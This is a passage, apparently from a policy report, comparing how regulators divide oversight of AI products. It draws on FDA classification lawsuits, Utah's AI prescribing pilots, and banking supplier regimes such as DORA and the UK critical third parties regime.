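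Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), focus more on how agencies that share a field can work together. Merging agencies can destroy expertise, so Freeman and Rossi generally prefer tools such as compulsory consultation, formal agreements and joint rules. One of their examples is US car regulation, where the environmental regulator controls greenhouse gases and the transport regulator controls fuel economy. The two agencies issued their standards together so that carmakers could design one fleet to meet both.

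A second reviewer can catch unsafe products that the first one misses. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of every 100 unsafe products. If a second reviewer independently checks all 100 and also misses a fifth, only 4 get past both.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed products looked safe because the company's test data left out the patients who would be harmed. A second reviewer with the same data would miss those 15 too. It would also miss 1 of the other 5, so 16 unsafe products would get through instead of 4.

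Two reviewers can also make each other less careful. If each assumes the other has checked how the dose software behaves when a doctor insists on a wrong figure, neither may test it. The FDA's standard form helps because a consulted reviewer who receives a precise question is less likely to leave it for someone else.

The EU's arrangement for medical devices gets less benefit from overlap than a system with two separate reviewers would, because a single notified body checks compliance with both laws, usually from one company's file. The second law adds questions, some of them useful, but no independent reviewer. Removing a question that device law already covers would therefore lose little protection.

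The AI Office is more independent of the medical-device authority. It supervises the model, can demand evidence directly from the provider, and may have seen the same weakness in the credit assistant. If it told the notified body what it knew about over-agreeable behaviour before the dose software went on sale, the body could test for a fault missing from the company's own file. But a notified body currently has no legal right to ask the AI Office for this information.

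## Choosing the easier regulator

Companies rarely admit to preferring one regulator because it is more lenient. But when they sue over which FDA center will regulate their product, they have to tell the court what each route would cost and what evidence each center would require. Three such lawsuits show unusually clearly what companies stand to gain or lose.

### Four liquids and two centers

A contrast agent makes part of the body easier to see on a scan. In the 1990s, four rival contrast agents used tiny gas bubbles. A doctor injects the bubbles into a vein, and they sharpen the picture of the heart by reflecting ultrasound. The patient later breathes out the gas.

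The FDA's devices center was reviewing the product from Molecular Biosystems, while its drugs center was reviewing those from Bracco, Sonus and DuPont Merck. In *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found all four products virtually identical in their important characteristics. The two centers nevertheless wanted very different evidence:

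| | Drugs center | Devices center |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the images are accurate | Trials in people | A study on dogs |
| People in safety tests | More than 500 | About 300 |
| Safety checks after the injection | At 24, 48 and 72 hours | Once, at least 48 hours later |
| Who knew which agent a patient received | Neither the company nor the patient | The company, the investigator and the patient |

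The drugs center had set the first two of its requirements for DuPont Merck, which estimated its extra costs at at least $1.5 million. Sonus estimated that its clinical studies had cost over $3 million more than the device route would have required.

The FDA had treated an earlier Molecular Biosystems product as a device since 1987. Bracco called this a "historical quirk", because that product had originally come with equipment for preparing the injection. When the FDA later considered moving the company's products to the drugs center, Molecular Biosystems asked it not to. The agency agreed in a March 1996 letter, which the competitors did not see until after they had sued.

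The competitors wanted the same rules for everyone, though they did not insist on the device route. They also wanted the FDA to hold back Molecular Biosystems' application until it had set those rules. Molecular Biosystems wanted its review to continue, and the FDA argued that the court should not intervene before the agency had answered the competitors' formal petitions.

In April 1997, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, ruling that the competitors would probably win because an agency must treat similar products alike unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The injunction froze the reviews of all four products until ten days after the FDA answered the petitions.

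The FDA responded to the lawsuit in July by putting all of the disputed agents under the drug rules, which ended the unequal classification, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. Molecular Biosystems kept its head start and still reached the market first. Seachrist (1998) reported in *FDA Approves First In Class Of Ultrasound Agents* that the FDA approved the company's product on the last day of 1997.

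### A spray for chemical burns

Prevor, a French company, makes a spray for factory workers splashed with acids or alkalis. The liquid is about 96% water and 4% a chemical called diphoterine. It washes the acid or alkali off the skin and neutralises it. Prevor had sold the spray as a medical device in other countries since 1996, and in August 2009 it asked the FDA to classify it the same way.

The dispute was about whether the spray achieved its primary purposes through chemical action, which a device may not do. Prevor attributed about 90% of the spray's effect to washing and 10% to neutralising. The FDA decided that the liquid was a drug because it worked "at least in part" through chemical action. The canister was a device, so the spray was a combination product, and the FDA gave the lead to its drugs center.

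Prevor sued in 2011. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the FDA's "in part" test, under which even a trace of chemical action could keep a product from being classified as a device. The judge also thought the FDA had failed to explain why it treated a similar product, a decontamination lotion with a sponge applicator, as primarily a device.

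The FDA reconsidered and again chose the drugs center, this time saying that chemical action only had to "meaningfully contribute" to the spray's purpose. Prevor sued again. In a second *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that test too, because contributing to a purpose is less than achieving it. But the judge refused to declare the spray a device and left the scientific question to the agency.

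In a January 2015 letter, the FDA assigned the spray to its drugs center for the third time (FDA, 2015). It compared the spray with a portable emergency shower. Industry standards require such a shower to deliver at least 20 gallons a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons in all, while Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon. The agency reasoned that if so little liquid could prevent burns, it must do so mainly by neutralising the chemical.

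This argument is persuasive, and the FDA could have made it in 2009, because Prevor's original request compared the spray with a shower. Prevor won twice in court, but after more than five years it had the same lead center it started with. The FDA had not yet examined whether the spray was safe or effective, because that review begins only when a company applies to sell its product.

### The price of being a drug

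Genus Medical Technologies makes Vanilla SilQ, a barium drink that coats the gut so that it shows up on X-ray. D.C. Circuit's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a federal appeals court ruling, records what Genus expected each route to cost:

- as a device, about $60,000 to obtain clearance
- as a drug, more than $500,000 to obtain approval, and then more than $186,000 a year to stay on the market.

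The drug route would therefore cost more than $1.4 million over five years. The figures are the company's own estimates, and the ruling gives no yearly figure for the device route.

Genus wanted the FDA to treat the drink as a device. The FDA accepted that the drink appeared to meet the legal definition of a device, but wanted to regulate all contrast agents under the same rules, and some of them work chemically and can only be drugs. The agency argued that when a product meets the definitions of both a drug and a device, the agency may choose between them.

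The court disagreed. Every device also meets the broader definition of a drug, so the FDA's reading would have let it regulate any device as a drug. The judges were troubled that the agency could not name a limit to this power. They held that the FDA must regulate devices as devices, except in combination products. They did not decide whether the drink was a device, because the FDA had only assumed that it was. Epstein Becker Green's *Genus Continues to Sow Confusion and May Prompt Congressional Action* stresses this point, which other accounts of the case had apparently missed.

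By August 2021, the FDA was preparing to move some approved drugs to the device rules, as Craven (2021) reported in *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*. Congress stopped this for contrast agents in December 2022 with a provision in a government spending law that classifies all of them as drugs, along with radioactive drugs and certain over-the-counter medicines. Genus therefore lost the cheaper route despite winning its case. The court's reading still applies to products that the provision does not cover.

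Bracco supported the FDA in the Genus case. In 1997, Bracco had asked for equal treatment under either set of rules. Once the FDA regulated contrast agents as drugs, equal treatment also meant that a new competitor would have to pay the costs Bracco had already paid.

### Why companies prefer one route

Cost is the most obvious reason to choose the easier regulator, and Genus's figures show how large the difference can be. A lighter standard of proof may be worth even more, because a company can budget for a fee, but a trial in 500 people might show that its product doesn't work.

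It is much harder to show that a company wanted a friendlier reviewer. Molecular Biosystems asked to stay with the center that had spent years on its earlier product. It may have expected leniency or just wanted reviewers who already understood the technology. The court's opinion does not show which.

Prevor had a real scientific dispute with the FDA about how its spray worked, and it stood to save money by winning. A company can have both a good argument and a financial motive for the same position.

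A regulator doesn't have to work out which motive came first. If both centers had required trials in people, Molecular Biosystems would have gained much less from staying with the devices center. Equal fees would weaken the incentive to choose the cheaper center. Neither change would have settled the argument about Prevor's spray, which depended on evidence about what the liquid does to skin.

### Changing the seller or the terms of sale

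AI companies in the EU can legally make two similar moves, but there is no documented case of either, and the main high-risk rules do not apply yet.

One way for a provider to change regulators is to license its model instead of selling a finished product. If a provider stopped selling its own hiring tool and licensed the model to an unrelated firm to build the same tool, supervision of the tool would move from the AI Office to a national authority under Article 75(1).

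The tool's legal requirements would stay the same, and the provider would give up control of the product and part of the profit. A company might still prefer a national authority with few AI specialists to the AI Office, or the reverse. Regulators would struggle to prove this motive, because most providers have ordinary commercial reasons to license their models.

A provider's second option is to exclude high-risk uses. When a bank turns an office chatbot into a tool for assessing borrowers, Article 25(2) of the AI Act normally requires the chatbot's original provider to give the bank the necessary information and reasonable technical access. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not change the chatbot into a high-risk system.

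A sentence in the terms of sale could therefore save the seller a lot of work. It resembles a disclaimer of medical use, except that EU law expressly gives this one legal effect.

A seller can have an honest reason to exclude a use. A company that has never tested its chatbot on loan applications, for example, should tell banks not to use it for them. The exclusion is harder to defend if the seller's terms forbid use in lending while its sales staff pursue lenders as customers. Article 25(2) does not directly address that case, but an authority could argue that the seller had not clearly excluded the use.

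### Utah's prescribing pilots

A third move is the state waiver, which Utah has documented. The state can temporarily relax its own rules so companies can try out AI products, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

Doctronic, which markets its software as an AI doctor, began using it in December 2025 to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licences, scope of practice, professional conduct and remote prescribing. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software renews prescriptions on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

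A newer pilot goes further by letting Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. Later, doctors check only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

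Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as medical practice, which states regulate, rather than as the work of a medical device. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator who sponsored the waiver law called this principle "doctor, not device".

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Gerke asked whether Nolla's app is a device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began.

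Both products look like devices under the FDA's four criteria for excluding decision-support software. Doctronic's software is not supporting a professional's decision once it renews prescriptions by itself. Nolla's app analyses photographs of the patient's face, which probably rules out the exclusion even while a doctor approves each prescription. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) also concludes from the FDA's guidance that Doctronic's software is a device.

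The FDA has said very little. Bressman noted in April that it had not commented publicly on the pilot. In July, a spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging medical innovation, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reporters, not the spokesperson, described the agency's approach as "hands-off". The spokesperson did not say whether the pilots needed authorisation or were lawful.

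Doctronic went ahead without the FDA, but the record does not show that it chose Utah to avoid the agency. The company said it had not been in contact with the FDA by April. The Next Web (2026) reports that Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require the FDA to be satisfied before the software expands. But Doctronic would have needed Utah's waiver even with FDA approval, because the state's licensing laws were a separate obstacle.

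Utah officials also did not consult the state's medical licensing board before Doctronic's launch, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the state to suspend the renewals. The board later called for a suspension too. Nolla worked with the board before starting its pilot, which suggests that the state or the companies learned from the dispute.

A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. It had not left committee when Bressman wrote. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law is at best unsettled, though supporters may see it as a clarification.

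### What the FDA's record suggests

Published precedents would let companies see how a regulator treated similar products. If the FDA had published its 1996 letter to Molecular Biosystems, the company's competitors could have objected almost a year earlier.

In the Prevor case, the FDA told the court that it generally cannot release classification decisions because they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It also backed away from precedents that helped Prevor. It said that it might have been wrong about the decontamination lotion and that its decision to treat wound-cleaning maggots as a device was a one-off.

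Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle in the EU, because an authority could explain why it supervises a hiring tool without revealing how the model works. Publishing such explanations would help companies that want to copy the description of a lightly regulated product. That seems acceptable, since their competitors and critics could then see what they were doing.

In the Bracco case, a court could order the FDA to choose a single route for like products or justify having two, because the FDA had made both decisions. Utah's commerce department and the FDA apply different laws, so no court can order them to require the same evidence.

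Courts would also have to decide which AI products are alike. Two prescribing tools might run on the same model, with one choosing from a fixed list of acne creams and the other writing its own recommendations. The shared model would be a poor reason to treat them the same, because what each tool can do without a doctor matters more.

**A binding early ruling** addresses uncertainty more directly. The FDA gave Prevor its first answer in about two months, and a company willing to accept such an answer can plan around it. But neither the FDA nor Utah could bind the other with its ruling.

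Utah could still use the idea by requiring a company to obtain the FDA's written position before its software prescribes without a doctor's approval. If the FDA said the software was a device, the company would have to satisfy the agency first. If the FDA declined to regulate it, Utah would know that no other regulator was checking the software.

Any such ruling should lapse when the product changes substantially. For example, a ruling on an app that drafts prescriptions for a doctor should not cover the same app once it sends them straight to a pharmacy.

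### The case for some choice

Being able to choose a regulator can help when a product fits badly into the existing rules. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, said the state wanted to support entrepreneurs whose AI tools may challenge current regulatory frameworks (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). A small state-supervised trial can also produce evidence about real patients that a company could not get by waiting for a new federal category.

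Even Bressman, a critic of the Doctronic pilot, agrees that device law is better suited to software with one narrow task than to a model that can interpret test results, choose doses and counsel patients. Bressman would license clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors, with national standards and testing before it starts work. On this view, a second kind of regulator could be an improvement if it examines the product properly.

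Nolla's pilot fits this argument fairly well. The app can select only from pre-approved treatments, it does not handle severe acne, and a doctor approved each prescription at first. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. A mistake could still hurt someone, but most mistakes would be minor.

The argument is weaker for Doctronic. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical board, pointed out that Doctronic's list of 190 medicines includes blood thinners, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and that officials were mostly taking the company's word that it could do the job. One study found that Doctronic's diagnoses matched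 human doctors' 80% of the time, but diagnosing a patient is a different task from deciding whether to renew a medicine.

Reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in one in every 1,000 renewals. The chance that 250 renewals contain no such mistake is 0.999^250, or about 78%. So the software would probably pass the review and make the mistake after doctors had stopped checking every prescription.

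Utah could reduce this risk by requiring many more reviews for blood thinners than for medicines where an error does little harm. It could also publish the mistakes that doctors catch and the number of renewals they check, so that the FDA and other states could use the results.

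## Supervising the supplier directly, as in banking

To keep banks from escaping scrutiny by outsourcing work, financial regulators hold a bank fully responsible for whatever it does with a supplier's product. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they also have power over some of the suppliers themselves.

Under this approach, the bank is responsible for its lending, and its regulators may also examine the work that suppliers do for it. This means no one has to choose a single regulator for the credit assistant and everything inside it.

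### The US Bank Service Company Act

A law Congress passed in 1962 lets a bank's federal regulator regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, "to the same extent" as if the bank performed them on its own premises. These include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar services. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

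The Act applies to any supplier that does covered work for a bank, however small, and doesn't require the supplier to be on a list of important firms. In practice, the three federal bank regulators concentrate on suppliers that many banks use, and they examine the largest together, with one agency in charge. This resembles the FDA's use of a lead center, except that the three bank regulators are separate agencies with the same legal power.

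The Act has no scale of fines for ordinary suppliers. Regulators can issue orders, and general banking law lets them penalise a contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in a serious violation or unsafe practice. They can also negotiate agreements with suppliers. In 2013 Jack Henry, which processes transactions for banks, signed one to improve its disaster planning after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its centres.

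It is unclear whether the Act covers the model provider behind the credit assistant. Drafting a loan recommendation looks like a clerical or statistical function, but the provider sells the software vendor access to its model and may have no contract with the bank. The Act covers services performed for a bank "by contract or otherwise", and "or otherwise" could extend to a supplier's supplier.

Credit unions fall outside the Act. Their federal regulator had a similar power, but it expired at the end of 2001. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that lawmakers restore it. A regulator might therefore be able to examine the credit assistant's vendor because the vendor has bank customers, but not if the vendor sold only to credit unions.

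### The EU's list of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides them with software, cloud computing, data analytics or similar services counts as a technology supplier. The EU directly oversees only suppliers designated as critical.

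The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets make these designations together. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the affected institutions are, how far those institutions rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. Reliance counts even if it runs through another supplier, as when a bank uses a provider's model inside another company's software.

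To decide which technology suppliers to designate as critical, the authorities started with the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Suppliers that are not designated can also ask to be.

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

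The overseer cannot fine a supplier merely for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can then make banks suspend or end their use of the service. For a supplier with many financial customers, this threat may matter more than the daily penalty.

*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports concerns that EU authorities may have limited control over American cloud providers, even though DORA's list of critical suppliers includes some of their EU subsidiaries. DORA partly addresses this problem by letting EU financial companies keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. But a subsidiary that sells a service may know little about how its parent company designed the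 service.

### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides whether a supplier comes under direct oversight, after consulting that supplier and the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

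The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier jointly. They can gather information, assess how well the supplier would cope with disruption, and make rules for it. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the regime's six fundamental rules to the broad principles that financial companies already follow. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, or restrict or ban its services to financial companies, but they cannot fine it.

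The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* stresses that this oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector. The oversight does not cover a supplier's dealings with hospitals or toy makers.

| | US Bank Service Company Act | EU DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can regulators reach? | Companies performing covered services for banks | Technology suppliers on the critical list | Suppliers the Treasury designates |
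| What triggers the power? | A bank outsources the work | Financial companies' dependence on a supplier they can't easily replace | A possible threat to financial stability or confidence |
| What can regulators demand? | Examination and compliance as if the bank did the work | Information, inspections and replies to recommendations | Information, resilience tests and compliance with special rules |
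| What are the penalties? | Orders, and fines for some serious misconduct | Daily penalties for obstruction; banks may have to stop using the service | Censure, restrictions or a ban, but no fines |

### No specialist model developer designated

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI model developer as a critical supplier. The EU authorities named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* notes that the list includes data centres, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms as well as cloud services.

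The UK Treasury made its first four designations on 13 July 2026, covering companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. A parliamentary committee had urged it to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The government described all four as cloud service providers and said it might add others.

The distinction isn't always clear, because Google both develops models and sells them through its cloud, and Microsoft's cloud service gives customers access to OpenAI's models. A financial regulator could ask either company whether that service would keep running if it lost a data centre. The regulator would find it harder to use a designation based on cloud services to find out how OpenAI trained a model.

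The EU may extend direct supervision to specialist AI developers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that these developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials gave no timetable.

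AI companies might welcome designation because banks may be more willing to buy from a supplier that a financial authority already inspects. The supplier would still have to answer the banks' questions, because designation doesn't relieve banks of their duties.

### What the bank has to check itself

On 17 April 2026, the three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, uses "model" to mean a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. A typical example is a formula that predicts which borrowers will default.

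A bank that buys such a model may not get to see its code, data or methods. Under the guidance, it is still sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to have its own staff or an outside party validate it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. If the model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank needs to adjust or replace it.

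The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its ordinary risk management. If the credit assistant combined a conventional default score with a language model that reads the applicant's documents, the guidance would apply only to the score.

The guidance is weak even for conventional models. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also used its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

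Leaving generative AI out is defensible. Comparing predicted defaults with actual ones is a good test of a formula, but it doesn't show whether a written loan recommendation relies on invented facts. Applying rules written for formulas to generative AI could add paperwork and improve safety little. But the exclusion also leaves banks with the least guidance on the models that are hardest for them to inspect.

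The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following a recent executive order, and mentions credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at. It suggests that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on the technology's sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

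On this view, the credit assistant needs closer attention if the bank lets it reject applicants than if a loan officer makes every decision. In the second case, the officer must still be prepared to disagree with the assistant.

The framework includes a component on suppliers, but it is written for examiners. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also comes from only one federal regulator. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions for AI examinations in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

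### The credit assistant under DORA

Suppose a bank in the EU buys the credit assistant from a small software vendor, which built it on another company's model. The bank records the vendor's contract in its DORA register. If the assistant supports an important function, which lending probably is, the bank must also record the subcontractors that the service depends on, including the model provider. The bank's contract must give it and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the vendor, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the vendor.

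The vendor is too small to be critical, so no EU authority oversees it directly. But if hundreds of banks depended on the same model through dozens of vendors, the banks' registers could show this, and the EU authorities could designate the model provider as critical.

Suppose a model whose provider is overseen under DORA goes offline for two days, and banks can't process applications. DORA was designed for this kind of failure. The lead overseer can investigate why the backup failed, inspect the provider and recommend changes. If the provider refuses to make them, banks may eventually have to use another model.

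Suppose instead that an update makes the model more likely to accept an applicant's unsupported claims about their income. The service stays online and nobody steals data. The overseer could still ask how the provider tests updates, because DORA lets it make recommendations on security and quality processes, including how suppliers introduce updates. The overseer might recommend that the provider give vendors more notice.

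The overseer would find it harder to decide that the model is too agreeable. DORA mentions the quality of services, so an ambitious overseer could argue that a model with poor judgment is a poor service. But the law is about operational resilience, and its overseers' job does not include deciding which applicants a model should believe.

The bank's supervisor can deal with the consequences more easily. It can require the bank to check payslips independently of the assistant or to stop using the assistant for some loans. These measures protect the bank but do not change the model.

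From December 2027, the supervisor can normally also enforce the AI Act's accuracy requirements for the credit assistant, but only the AI Office can enforce the duties attached to the model.

### Insurers and their model vendors

DORA covers insurers as well as banks. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators have no power as broad as the one the Bank Service Company Act gives bank regulators. A state can examine an insurer that uses a model to set premiums, but it often has no direct authority over the company that sold the model.

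The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which state regulators use to draft common rules, has so far worked mainly through insurers. It adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers are responsible for decisions that AI makes or supports, even if another company built the system. Regulators expect insurers to investigate their vendors and, where appropriate, to negotiate audit rights and a promise to cooperate with official inquiries.

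A large insurer may be able to get those terms, but a small one has little leverage over a vendor that serves the whole industry. The small insurer may then be unable to answer the regulator's questions.

State insurance regulators have some indirect leverage over model vendors. In many states, insurers have to file their rates for certain kinds of insurance, and a regulator can object to a rate if nobody will explain the model behind it. Some vendors therefore file information about their models directly with regulators, much as a supplier sends the FDA a master file. Regulators have less leverage over models used to choose which claims to investigate, because insurers don't file those decisions for approval.

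The NAIC set up a task force on third-party data and models in 2024 to consider direct oversight of vendors. Under a draft framework from late 2025, vendors whose data or models insurers use would register with state regulators and provide information on request. The NAIC cannot make law, so even a finished framework would bind vendors only in states that adopted it.

Insurance regulators have less power over vendors than regulators who supervise suppliers directly, but they often ask a more useful question. Because rate law forbids unfair discrimination, an insurance regulator reviewing a pricing model has to consider whether its results are justified, while an examiner checking a cloud provider's backup systems does not.

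### Reliable service, unreliable answers

Financial supervisors currently worry most about security and disruption. In August 2026, the EU's three financial authorities jointly called for stronger protection against cyber risks from advanced models (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). In October, Reuters reported that American regulators were asking banks about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defence, and control over autonomous systems. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

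This is a sensible priority, because a successful attack could stop payments within minutes. But a shared model can also lead many banks to make errors at once without interrupting any service. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes central bank research which found that institutions using the same AI technology for different tasks could still face shared risks.

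Suppose 40 banks use the same model, and each approves 5,000 loans a month. An update leads each bank to approve 50 more bad loans a month, or 1% of its usual total, on the basis of false income claims. Each bank might attribute its bad loans to chance or a weaker economy, although the update is causing 2,000 a month across all 40 banks. Borrowers may not miss a payment until months later, so even a bank that monitors its results carefully would learn of the problem late.

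A financial authority could detect the pattern earlier if it knew which banks used the model, when the provider updated it and how approvals changed afterwards. Authorities can get the first from DORA's registers, but they would need to collect the other two for a purpose that the supplier regimes do not clearly include.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. It finds that legal duties usually fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised companies. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

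### Several inspectors at one provider

If medical regulators gained the same power over suppliers, a model provider might have to explain its backup systems to one authority for its bank customers and to another for its hospital customers, giving mostly the same answers. Separate questions about the model's behaviour would be easier to justify, because testing how a model handles loan applications reveals little about how it handles medicine doses.

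Financial regulators share some of this work. The US agencies conduct joint examinations, and in January 2026 the EU authorities agreed with their British counterparts to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers. These arrangements connect regulators with similar responsibilities and don't include the FDA or a toy-safety authority. A provider designated under DORA would still answer to the AI Office for its model.

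Each inspection also needs people who understand the technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports about 30 supervisors at the EU authorities for DORA oversight. That is fewer than two for each of the 19 suppliers, although national authorities contribute staff to the inspection teams. Overseeing model developers as well would stretch these supervisors further, and the AI Office is trying to hire the same people who are best qualified to examine a language model.

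The banking approach also relies on customers that regulators already supervise. Bank examiners can ask what a bank buys and order it to stop using a dangerous product. No one supervises the family that buys a talking toy, and supplying toy makers does not bring a model provider under the Bank Service Company Act, DORA or the UK regime.

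## Proposals for dividing responsibility, tested on the same three products

Like a drug-coated stent, the dose software is one finished product that takes several kinds of expertise to judge. A pharmacist can check a dose, for example, but may not know how to tell whether the test cases were in the model's training data. The makers of both products also need one contact who can tell them what evidence will be enough. A lead regulator could do this for the dose software, much as a lead center does for the stent.

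### Where the comparison with combination products fails

The FDA's centers share a Commissioner and one main statute, so the agency can settle a dispute between them over a stent. An AI regulator in another department would apply its own law, and neither it nor the FDA could overrule the other.

The FDA would also review either part of a stent, the tube or the medicine, if a company sold it separately, so choosing a lead only decides which of two existing reviewers is in charge. In the United States, the dose software has a reviewer only as a finished product, so naming the FDA as lead gives the company a contact but leaves the model inside the software without a regulator.

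The third difference is scale. Many drug companies fill the same type of empty syringe, but one model can serve thousands of products and change in all of them at once.

A model's contribution is also harder to measure than a drug's or a device's. In the FDA's example of an implant that blocks a tumour's blood supply and releases chemotherapy, studies had tested the blockage and the drug separately. Removing the model from the dose software stops it working altogether, while removing the company's prompt and medicines list leaves a chatbot that may handle doses quite differently. Swapping in another model can show how far an error depends on the model, but not which company should have prevented it.

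Congress could deal with the first difference by giving someone authority to settle disputes. The second is more serious, because no method of choosing a lead regulator can help if nobody has power over the model.

### The product's regulator leads and consults AI experts

Under this design, the FDA would lead on the dose software and ask AI specialists specific questions, as its drugs center asks its devices center about a needle. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is close to this design, since the agency proposes to evaluate the finished product and not the model alone.

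AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a good reason to start with the product. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, concluded that FDA-style review works best on a finished application, where a reviewer can check whether it is safe and does what its maker promises. The institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

AI Now also wanted regulators to ask whether AI products bring any benefit, which it thought AI policy had neglected. For the dose software, the FDA could ask whether doctors choose better doses with it than with an ordinary reference table, a question that a regulator examining only the model would have no reason to raise.

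The weakness of this design is that AI specialists would repeat work for each product that uses the same model. If 300 regulated products used one model and the specialists spent ten days on each, they would need 3,000 days. If they instead spent 200 days examining the model once and two days on each product, they would need 800. The true figures could be very different, but the first approach wastes more time with every product added.

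The specialists would also advise a regulator that has power over the product's maker but usually not over the model provider. If they found that the model gave in to insistent doctors, the FDA could make the medical-software company work around the problem, but that would not make the credit assistant or the toy any safer.

### A central regulator approves models

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release.

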